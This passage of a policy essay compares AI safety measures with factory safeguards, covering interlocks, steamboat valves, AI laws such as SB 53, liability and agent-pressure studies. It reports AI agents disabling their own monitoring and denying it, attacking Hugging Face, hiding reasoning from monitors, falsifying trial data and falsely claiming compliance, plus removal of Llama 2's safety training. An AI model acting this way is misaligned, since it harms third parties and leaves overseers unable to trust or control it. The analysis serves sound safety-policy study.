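Anthropic's misuse classifiers are the closest AI equivalent of the light barrier. The current version needs far less computing than the first, so Anthropic reduced the burden and kept the protection, as the German insurers urge machine builders to do. If the pattern seen in factories holds for AI, the current version should also be less likely to be removed than the first.

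This remedy doesn't work for a promise to pause. A developer can shorten a pause or use the time well, but no design can eliminate the delay, because the delay itself provides the protection.

DGUV also asked the experts what helps most to stop people from defeating safeguards. The most popular answer was intelligent safeguards (72.4%), such as cameras that can distinguish people from machinery and controls that detect when someone has defeated a safeguard. A clear commitment by management came next (66.9%), while 48.8% chose tougher action after an incident. The survey collected opinions and didn't test whether any of these measures worked.

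A company has its best chance to get a workable safeguard when it buys the machine. In large firms, 65.2% of respondents said their company took the defeating of safeguards into account when buying machinery, compared with 34.0% in firms with fewer than 50 employees. That may help explain why defeating is more common in small firms. Small firms also have less influence over what a builder offers, and many have no full-time safety specialist.

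DGUV also states that every respondent who found defeating safeguards acceptable or tolerable came from a small firm. This can't be right, because 18.6% of respondents held that view and only 14% worked in or for small firms.

No comparable survey exists for AI, but small deployers probably face similar difficulties. A company with three programmers is unlikely to negotiate with Google over content filters or employ someone to review an agent's permissions. It will mostly use the default settings, so the developer's choice of defaults matters most for small deployers, who are also the least able to judge them.

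### Who holds the key

American steamboats in the early nineteenth century had safety valves that released steam when boiler pressure got too high. Crews weighed the valves down because higher pressure made the boats faster. Boilers exploded, often killing passengers.

Congress first tried to change the crews' behaviour. The Steamboat Act of 1838 required them to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped for passengers or cargo, and set a $200 penalty for failing to. A crew member whose negligence killed someone was guilty of manslaughter. In a lawsuit over an explosion, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could prove otherwise. The act also required boiler inspections every six months, but it did not specify how to test a boiler, and the boat's owner paid the inspector's fee. The crew still controlled the valve, and the explosions continued.

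The Steamboat Act of 1852 took some of that control away. It required inspectors to test the boilers on passenger steamers under pressure every year and certify a maximum working pressure, and it made overloading a safety valve a crime. If the inspectors thought it necessary, they could also take one valve "wholly away from the control" of the crew and secure it themselves. Even if the crew weighed down the other valve, the boiler would still release steam through the one they couldn't touch. The inspectors now had federal salaries and no stake in when the boat arrived.

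Deaths from explosions fell in the years after the 1852 act, but the act also introduced licences for engineers and rules for boiler iron, so it is impossible to tell how much the locked valves contributed. Disasters still happened. In 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana*, one of which had just been hastily repaired, exploded on the Mississippi and more than a thousand people died.

Modern factories can keep workers away from the switch in a similar way. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* suggests mounting interlocks out of reach, or locking up the keys so that only supervisors can get them, and adding alarms that go off when someone bypasses a safeguard. These measures depend on supervisors wanting the safeguards to stay on. At the car-parts plant that Gonzalez inspected, the managers themselves had bypassed the devices.

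When a developer runs an AI model on its own servers, users and deployers can't switch off its safeguards, much like a worker without the key. The developer can also repair a weak safeguard for every customer at once, while a machine builder would have to reach every factory. But the developer has a schedule to keep and rivals to beat, as the steamboat's captain did, and no inspector or other outsider holds a key to its safeguards.

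A developer gives up even this control if it publishes the model's weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then retrain the model or run it without the developer's classifiers or monitors. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) reported removing the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. Meta could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

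*Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has warned of a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from increasingly powerful open models. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so Altman has a commercial reason to say this, but developers do lose control of a model when they release its weights. Open weights also benefit safety. Huang and colleagues could measure how much safety training reduced a model's reasoning ability because they could download the model and retrain it.

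Developers of open models can try to leave out a dangerous ability from the start, as an engineer might design a machine too weak to crush a hand. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of a model's training data in *Deep Ignorance*. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, far more than models protected by other methods. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering is also less promising for cyberattacks, because finding a software flaw and fixing it take largely the same skills.

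### Machine-safety law

OSHA's general standard on machine guarding requires American employers to protect operators and others nearby from hazards such as rotating parts and flying chips. A separate standard requires lockout during servicing, and employers must check at least once a year that workers are following the procedures. Minor adjustments during production are exempt from lockout only if the employer provides another effective form of protection. OSHA fines the employer even if a worker removed the guard. In 2025 the maximum fine was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one.

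Most workplaces seldom see an inspector. In the early 2020s OSHA and its state partners had about 1,850 inspectors for more than eight million workplaces, or one for every 4,300. Inspections do seem to help, though. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, found that injuries fell by 9.4% at workplaces California had picked at random for inspection, compared with similar workplaces it had not picked. The random choice matters because inspectors usually go where accidents have already happened, and injuries there might have fallen anyway. But the result covers all injuries, so it doesn't show how many safeguards workers or managers put back.

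An accident and an investigation don't always change a company's habits. After the British machinist almost lost a finger in a milling machine, an HSE inspector returned and found the company still using the machine with its interlock disabled. The court fined the company £5,000.

In Germany the inspectors also have a financial reason to look for defeated safeguards. Companies must belong to an accident insurer, which collects contributions, pays for workers' injuries and sends inspectors to their premises. After the 2006 study, the insurers wrote a training module for inspectors and published examples of good machine design, according to DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015). They also worked on technical standards, and the rules for companies that operate machines began to cover defeating. Defeating was still common in the later survey, but no one knows how common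 it would have been without the insurers' work.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to make guards that are not easy to bypass, as the older rules did. Machinery must also record interventions in its safety software, which nobody can see from outside the machine, and keep a log of the versions installed over the previous five years. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine in a way that affects safety can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. If a safety component uses machine learning that changes its own behaviour, an independent body must assess it.

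### What AI safety law requires

The leading AI developers now have legal duties too, but they mostly write their own safety rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has nearly the same requirements. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI.

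The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a 2025 code of practice offers one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when it came out, but the act's duties apply to every developer that offers such a model in the EU.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

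| | What it requires | May a developer weaken its framework? | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Yes, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days | State emergency office receives reports; attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, but report within 72 hours | Yes, on the same terms | New office in the financial regulator; attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
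| EU code and AI Act | Framework, risk assessment, a report on each model, and outside evaluation with some exceptions | Yes, but it must explain the change to the EU's AI Office, and risks must stay acceptable | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Auditors that the companies hire | None announced |

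SB 53 lets a developer drop a safeguard by revising its published framework, as long as it makes the change openly and doesn't mislead anyone about it, whereas a factory manager can't make a missing guard legal by publishing a new policy. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from giving up its promise to pause. It does prohibit a developer from keeping a strict rule on its website and ignoring it in practice, which before 2026 might have harmed only the developer's reputation.

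There is a case for this flexibility. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence when making rules too early might lock in bad policies and waiting too long might leave people exposed. The companies design the precautions because they have much of the expertise, and the state verifies their claims. But verification is still weak. The report concludes that California needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to use any.

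The American auditors may resemble the 1838 boiler inspectors, whom the boat owners paid. Companies in many industries pay their own auditors, and this can work if someone else sets the standard and punishes auditors who ignore it. Whether the accord can work this way depends on standards that were still due in early December.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The smallest company that counts as a large developer has revenue of $500 million, so a $1 million fine is 0.2% of its annual revenue, though several violations could add up to more. New York originally set its maximum fine at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state cut these to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect. Lobbying by the technology industry also weakened SB 53, according to Winshell's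 *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025).

### The first test cases

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports the group's allegation that OpenAI released a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level. The framework called for protections against a High-risk model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research.

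OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said these protections were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

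OpenAI may have interpreted its rule honestly. But if a developer can decide what its framework means on the day it releases a model, it has little need for the procedure for changing it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. In February the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

SB 53 also did not cover the Hugging Face attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. The law's definitions help explain why. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An incident can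 also count if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour. This is similar to requiring a factory to report its worst explosions but not a disabled interlock.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta still opened a formal investigation into OpenAI and served it with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November the state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing protections during tests, breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its precautions.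 It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with information already public.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports. As of early December, the state's claims were still only allegations.

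The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary agreements. Kahn describes one exception, an October order from the White House that required leading AI companies to disclose any known incidents of agents acting on their own and to help the organisations affected. Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would give the government the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That power would be the closest AI equivalent of the inspectors' locked valve. The draft would also override state AI laws, so it could strengthen or weaken protection, depending on how willing Washington was to use the power.

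### Who pays for the harm

American employers generally have to pay for work injuries through workers' compensation, whoever was at fault. In return, an injured worker usually can't sue the employer. Most employers buy insurance for this, and insurers adjust premiums based on past claims for all but the smallest firms. This gives those firms a financial reason to prevent injuries even if no inspector ever visits. Suppose a firm has a payroll of $10 million and its insurer charges $5 for every $100 of it, or $500,000 a year. Many claims might raise that premium by 30%, to $650,000, while a good record might lower it by 20%, to $400,000.

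In the earlier milling machine example, a manager who keeps all the time saved by the bypass comes out ahead only if they bear less than 41% of the expected loss. Compensation raises the employer's share of that loss, though usually not to 100%, because it covers medical bills and part of the lost wages but not pain.

Historical studies suggest that making employers pay for injuries works best where they can control the danger. *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (Chelius, 1976) found fewer deaths from machinery after American states replaced negligence lawsuits with workers' compensation. *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (Fishback, 1987) found more deaths in coal mines after the same change. Miners worked far apart with little supervision, so it would have been expensive for companies to make them more careful.

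AI has no equivalent system. People harmed by an AI product can sue, as the Raines have done, but they often have to prove that the company was careless or its product defective. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Kahn compares this to laws in many places that make a tiger's owner responsible for anyone the tiger hurts.

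Support for strict liability grew in autumn 2026 as companies disclosed more incidents involving their AI agents. Strict liability would shift the risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue, according to *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026). Members of Congress proposed several changes to the law, though not all would impose strict liability. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under both civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

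Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports the senators' argument that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The argument is strong for incidents like the Hugging Face attack, where the victim is another company, the losses are limited and the developer controls the test. A developer that expected to pay for every such break-in would have a reason to run its monitors during tests, even if they slowed the work.

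Liability is a weaker incentive when the harm is catastrophic. Suppose a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage. It can't pay more than it has, so it bears at most 10% of the loss, and a precaution can look too expensive to the company even when the benefit to everyone else far exceeds the cost. Compulsory insurance would normally help, since insurers demand precautions. But the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several campaign groups filed against five AI developers, cites a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

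Kahn notes other objections to strict liability. It might not work at all, and it could discourage companies from publishing open models. A developer that has released its weights can no longer monitor or correct the model, so, like the coal companies, it would be paying for conduct it can't control. Strict liability might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay when a hospital misuses its model might prefer to sell medical services itself.

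### The seat-belt interlock

Nearly every American car of the 1974 model year had an interlock that stopped it from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts. Federal regulators had effectively required it. The interlock seemed like a strong safeguard because it worked automatically, protected the person it inconvenienced and was backed by law.

Drivers hated the interlock, and many defeated it. Some found that a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. In October 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring the interlock or a warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds.

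The interlock had worked for many people. *Safety Belt Use in Automobiles with Starter-Interlock and Buzzer-Light Reminder Systems* (Robertson, 1975) found more belt use in cars with the interlock than in cars with only a reminder. The requirement lasted about a year because it annoyed millions of voters every day, who couldn't see the deaths it prevented. Putting a safeguard into law therefore doesn't protect it if the people it burdens can get the law changed. The strictest AI measures burden a handful of developers. They have fewer votes than drivers, but the changes to SB 53 show that the technology industry can influence legislators.

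Congress removed the interlock but left the seat belts in the cars. In 1984, when about 14% of Americans wore them, New York passed the first state law requiring adults to do so. Other states followed, police ran campaigns, and carmakers fitted better reminders. By the 2020s about 91% of people in front seats wore belts. The interlock had lost badly in 1974, but these other measures achieved most of its purpose. They took decades, and many people died unbelted in the meantime.

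Police could enforce seat belt laws because an officer at the roadside can see whether a driver is wearing a belt, but no outsider can see whether an AI developer has its monitors running during a test. OpenAI's monitors were off when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the public learned this only because the company disclosed it afterwards.

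## Where does the comparison fail?

A machinist who disables a door switch puts their own hands at risk, but when OpenAI tested models without its usual monitors, the damage reached Hugging Face, a company with no part in the test. Differences like this affect how well we can use the factory record to predict whether AI safety measures will be kept. Some make removal more likely than in factories, and others make it less likely.

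### Who gets hurt

The argument's third premise is that the harm is rare, delayed or falls on others. For machine operators it is usually just rare, since the robot or cutter hits whoever is working at it. Operators therefore have a strong personal reason to keep a safeguard, yet many disable it. People who risk their own fingers will probably risk a stranger's safety more readily, so AI measures that protect strangers should be more likely to disappear than machine safeguards.

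The difference is smaller than it looks. Factory managers also disable safeguards, as at the car-parts plant that Gonzalez inspected, and an AI developer is more like a manager than an operator. Some AI harm also falls on the person who dropped the safety measure. For example, a programmer who leaves an agent unsupervised may lose their own work if it deletes the wrong files.

A catastrophe that affected everyone would also affect the developer's staff. Like the machinist, they would be at risk themselves but the danger would seem remote, so they might drop the measure anyway.

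### Injuries and forecasts

Inspectors know what an unguarded robot can do to a hand because they have seen the injuries many times. Nobody has comparable records of AI systems permanently escaping human control, so developers have to rely on forecasts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several point out that AI's risks have produced no consensus like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

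This uncertainty makes removal more likely, because anyone who wants to drop a measure can call the danger speculative, and nobody can cite casualty figures to refute them. But they may be right. OpenAI's delay in releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, may have been needless. OpenAI withheld it in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, then released it that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

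Dropping an AI safety measure doesn't reduce protection if the danger it addressed was never real, so it doesn't count here as removing a safeguard. A simple count of dropped measures will therefore overstate the loss of safety by an unknown amount.

A good outcome doesn't prove that dropping a measure was sensible. Suppose ten developers each drop a measure against a different danger, and each danger has a 10% chance of being real. On average, nine will see nothing go wrong and feel vindicated, while the tenth may do more damage than all ten saved by dropping their measures. It is fairer to judge a developer by the evidence it gathered beforehand. OpenAI, for example, released smaller versions of GPT-2 first and watched for misuse for nine months before releasing the full model.

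### Learning from accidents

Many machine-safety rules exist because people got hurt. In an article about a 1996 airliner crash (put online by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, 2022), the journalist William Langewiesche calls the most common air accidents "procedural". They result from a single obvious mistake, such as taking off with ice on the wings, and have a simple remedy. Many machine accidents are similar: if someone is injured at a machine whose interlock doesn't work, the remedy is to repair the interlock.

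AI developers can also learn from small accidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of its models and introduced an alignment test that a new model must pass before staff can use it. Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, whom Mowshowitz quotes, that the company had paused a large training run for a future model while it added safeguards. When harm is recent, the third premise is weaker and developers are less likely to remove safeguards.

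In July, OpenAI took an internal system offline for more testing after finding problems with an unreleased model. One employee thought it boded well that the company did this even though it meant slower internal work. But in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz warned that a company that only ever patches the latest small failure is "sitting on a time bomb".

Which of them is right depends on whether small and large failures have the same causes. A fence around a machine prevents both bruises and crushed skulls, so factory managers who study bruises learn something about deaths. But suppose an AI system could cause a catastrophe only if it were capable enough to evade the monitors that caught its predecessors. Developers would then learn little about the catastrophe from small accidents with those predecessors.

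Safety measures against harm of that kind are more likely to be removed than those in a factory, because years pass without an accident. The first accident may then be so large that restoring the measure no longer helps. Aviation reduces this problem by collecting reports of errors before they cause a crash. LSE's *Why flying is safer than ever* (2018) quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow as saying that such a database "often generates counterintuitive findings about system flaws". AI companies could share near misses in the same way, but California's reporting law did not cover even the Hugging Face attack.

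### A handful of developers

Germany has many thousands of metalworking firms, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models. The rate at which people remove safeguards in thousands of workshops is therefore a poor guide to how often those few companies will remove theirs.

Suppose that every workshop and every developer has a 25% chance of removing a certain safeguard, and that each decides independently. Among 10,000 workshops, the share that remove it will almost certainly be between 23% and 27%. Among five developers, there is a 76% chance that at least one removes it. If a single developer without the safeguard could cause a catastrophe, that 76% chance matters more than each developer's 25% chance.

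Real developers are racing each other, so their decisions aren't independent. In the extreme case all five do the same thing, so there is a 75% chance that they all keep the safeguard and a 25% chance that they all drop it. Imitation makes it less likely that at least one developer drops the safeguard, but far more likely that all five do.

Journalists and former employees read the leading developers' policies closely, and no workshop gets that kind of attention. Developers are therefore less likely to remove a safety measure openly, since they would have to defend the decision in public. Public attention gives much less protection to measures that outsiders can't see, such as monitors during an internal test. It also has little effect on users and deployers, who are as numerous as workshops and as hard to watch, so the factory record is a better guide to their behaviour than to the developers'.

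### How long a safeguard lasts

A fence can protect a robot cell for decades, but an AI safety measure may be out of date in months because the next model behaves differently. This makes removals hard to count, since a developer may retire a measure after replacing it with a better one. For example, counting the retirement of Anthropic's first misuse classifiers as a removal would be misleading, because the replacement was harder to bypass.

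A safety measure can also stop working while it is still in place. Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In September 2026 the publication Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing anything down, including some that would take a human expert about half an hour. The model can also manipulate its written reasoning to hide incriminating information. OpenAI acknowledged that this makes the reasoning a less reliable sign of whether a model is aligned. No one has removed the monitors, but they now offer less protection.

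The pace also bears on the second premise, that whoever is burdened by a measure can remove it. A fence around a machine stays up unless someone takes it down, but a developer has to adapt and retest many of its measures for each new model, so it can lose one by not getting round to that work. Suppose a measure has a 90% chance of surviving each change of model, and the developer changes models four times a year. Its chance of still being there after two years is 0.9⁸, or 43%, even if nobody decides to abandon it.

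This makes removal more likely, but frequent changes also let an AI developer replace an awkward measure when it releases its next model, before users get into the habit of avoiding it. A workshop may have to use the same awkward door for twenty years.

### When the AI system disables the safeguard

A robot does not open its own safety gate, but in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during routine coding work and that one agent had then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

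The first two premises assume that a measure burdens someone who can remove it. Although an agent earns no bonus for meeting a quota and feels no physical strain, it does have an instruction to finish a task. Several research groups have tested whether that instruction has the same effect as a production target.

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, tested agents on three existing sets of tasks, which they adapted, and on a medical scenario they added. The existing tasks involved planning trips, using websites or operating software tools. The agents had strict rules, and the most obvious way to complete each task broke a rule. In one task, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. Some tasks were impossible within the rules, and the right response was to refuse and explain why.

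Jiang and Tang measured rule-following at every step. If K rules apply at step t and the agent satisfies c of them, it scores c/K for that step, and its overall score is the average over all T steps:

Score = (1/T) × Σ (cₜ/Kₜ)

For example, an agent that follows all four rules for five steps and then breaks one of them for the next five scores 87.5%. An agent succeeded if it reached the goal, even by breaking a rule, or if it gave a justified refusal when the task was impossible.

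| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. In the Tokyo task, the agent ran out of trains to try and decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the request contained no urgent language, it refused.

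Jiang and Tang's results only partly support their conclusion that agents sacrifice safety to succeed. Under pressure, success rose for GPT-4o and slightly for Llama, but the other three models broke more rules and achieved less. GPT-4o's rule-following score fell by 23% of its starting value, about the same as the smallest model's 24%, and even under high pressure it followed more rules than the three weakest models did under low pressure. These results weigh against Jiang and Tang's argument that better reasoning makes the problem worse, which they base on the stronger models' more elaborate excuses.

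For GPT-4o, neither stating the rules more prominently nor asking it to check its own plan reduced the drop. Shielding the part of the agent that makes decisions from urgent messages and failed attempts helped more, shrinking Gemini's drop from 22.4 points to 12.5. Similarly, a factory could try hiding the production target from the person who decides whether to open a guard.

The models were already old when the study came out in March 2026. GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and the others from 2025. A follow-up in September, by Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, repeats the figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also proposes that an agent chooses the action a with the lowest loss:

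L(a) = P × f(a) + λ × v(a)

Here f(a) is the chance that the action fails to reach the goal, v(a) is 1 if the action breaks a rule and 0 if not, and λ is the penalty for breaking a rule. The pressure P increases as the remaining work outgrows the remaining time and as the user sounds more urgent. If following the rule is sure to fail and breaking it is sure to succeed, the agent breaks it once P exceeds λ. This resembles the machinist's choice between lost time and a possible injury. But Jiang and colleagues present the equations as a conceptual aid and did not measure λ, so the equations can't predict when a particular model will break a rule.

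Researchers have found the same problem in newer models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in 40 simulated workplaces where a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. In one case, an agent had to invite 50 patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified, so it changed the laboratory results of 25 others. In a version covering 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.7 broke the rules in none of 80 runs, GPT-5.5 in 21%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44% and Grok 4.20 in 63%. The rate rose between earlier and newer models in four product families and fell in five, so newer models are not reliably safer.

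In November, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of persistence on 12 open models. An agent could complete each task only by breaking a rule, which in one version appeared in a company document. When the software told agents to see the task through and sent them back to work if they stopped, the violation rate rose from 32.2% to 43.6%. The agents had nearly always seen the rule before breaking it. In about a third of 178 sampled violations, the agent falsely reported that it had complied. When the user stated the rule in the request, agents pushed to persist broke it only 8.5% of the time.

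Agents can also break a limit together without any of them doing anything forbidden. *EAIR* (2026) gave teams of agents a shared spending cap. The teams exceeded it in 48 of 60 runs. In 47 of those 48 runs, several agents had each made payments that were individually permissible. This resembles Rasmussen's account of the Zeebrugge ferry.

These percentages don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks in which rules and goals conflict. But the experiments do show that an agent, and not only an impatient person, can now remove a safeguard, which makes removal more likely than in a factory. Unlike a plant manager, a developer can test the model in a situation thousands of times before release and retrain every copy at once. Rates on the same tasks ranged from 0% to 63%, which suggests that such work can make a large difference. The developer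 can also put the safeguard where the agent has no access to it, as the steamboat inspectors did with the second valve.

### Arguing from precedent

Machine safeguards are one of many possible comparisons for AI. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons, including to a brain, a weapon and electricity. Maas warns that every new technology allows several comparisons, that each favours different policies, and that a comparison can hide an important feature or suggest one that doesn't exist.

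One of Maas's examples is the publication of risky research. In computer security, publishing a flaw has usually helped defenders, because they can fix it. Some people apply this lesson to AI, but AI may exploit weaknesses in society that are much harder to fix than software.

The comparison with machine safeguards leaves out attackers, and Maas recommends checking for such omissions. Workers disable a gate switch to get on with their jobs, whereas some people try to trick AI models to hurt others. A misuse filter can therefore fail even if the developer, the deployer and every honest user want to keep it. The German insurers' remedy for machines, making the safeguard less of a nuisance, does nothing to discourage an attacker.

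Hatz defends imperfect comparisons. The works Hatz reviews use nuclear history to borrow concepts, learn what doesn't work and make ambitious policies thinkable, and AI need not closely resemble a nuclear weapon for any of this. The record of disabled machine safeguards is useful in the same way. A developer can ask whether a safety measure gives people an incentive to defeat it, regardless of how often safeguards are defeated in German factories.

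But the argument from machines is also a prediction, so the two cases must be alike in whatever causes people to remove safeguards. Hatz mentions two further problems with historical lessons: the record may be biased, and nuclear weapons emerged only once. The machine record contains many thousands of cases, though each is less like a frontier AI company than the Manhattan Project was.

### Aviation and nuclear power

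Aviation and nuclear power mostly keep their costly safeguards on. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that strict rules need not hold back a technology. It points out that a 1958 law put oversight of American aviation safety under one agency, and that regulation has contributed to a more than 1,000-fold improvement in flight safety. Better engines and navigation helped too, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the rules.

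Choosing aviation as the better comparison because its safeguards stay on would be circular. The choice should depend on who controls the safeguards and what they stand to lose.

| | Machine workshops | Airlines and nuclear plants | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the people in control share the danger? | Operators do; managers mostly don't | Pilots and plant operators do | Rarely, except in a catastrophe |
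| Do they need a regulator's permission to operate? | Usually not | Yes | Generally not |
| Do outsiders learn of a serious failure? | Often only after an injury | Usually | Often only if the company or a victim discloses it |

Airlines satisfy the three premises about cost, control and harm because maintenance takes time and money every day, staff can skip a check, and crashes are rare. Aviation shows how much the argument's exception, "unless something prevents it", can cover, but it doesn't refute the argument. Hudson (2003) notes in *Applying Lessons of High Risk Industries to Health Care* that pilots share the danger with their passengers, and that crashes are so disastrous that politicians, the public and the industry soon took safety seriously.

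Regulators in both industries also use safety cases, in which a company argues from evidence that its design is safe. Some researchers want AI developers to produce them too. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) predicts that AI will have trouble reaching the certainty that nuclear applications require. If a regulator required a convincing case before each release, a developer would have to prove a measure unnecessary before dropping it, whereas at present critics usually have to prove it was needed.

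Leading AI developers are few and prominent, like airlines, but they can mostly operate without a licence. Their situation is closer to that of airlines in aviation's early decades, before regulators had much power. Programmers who use AI agents are more like machinists.

Strict regulation doesn't guarantee that safeguards stay on. Before the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, operators disabled several of the reactor's protections to run a test, although later investigators put more of the blame on the reactor's design. Reason observed in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) that the risk to passengers still varied between airlines in 1995, even though they flew similar aircraft and trained their staff to similar standards.

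### Which cases become public

News reports about AI, like accident files, leave out uneventful cases. Newspapers cover a developer that abandons a safety promise, but not a filter that is still running.

Suppose developers have 100 costly measures, of which they remove 20 and keep 80. If the public hears about half of the removed measures but only 5% of the kept ones, it will know of ten that were removed and four that were kept. From those 14 cases, the removal rate will seem to be 71%, when it is actually 20%.

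Public reports can also make removals look rarer than they are, because companies announce the sacrifices they make for safety and have reasons to keep quiet about monitors they never switched on. If 20 of 100 safeguards are removed, and the public hears about a tenth of the removals and a quarter of the survivals, it will know of two removals and 20 survivals. The removal rate will then appear to be 9% instead of 20%.

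Both biases probably affect what outsiders know about AI. Rewritten policies are public and attract critics, so the known cases may exaggerate how often developers weaken their published promises. Changes to internal tests are mostly secret, so the known cases probably understate how often developers relax these tests. Researchers could avoid both errors by listing the measures in force on a given day and checking each one a year later, but they would need the developers' cooperation to check internal measures.
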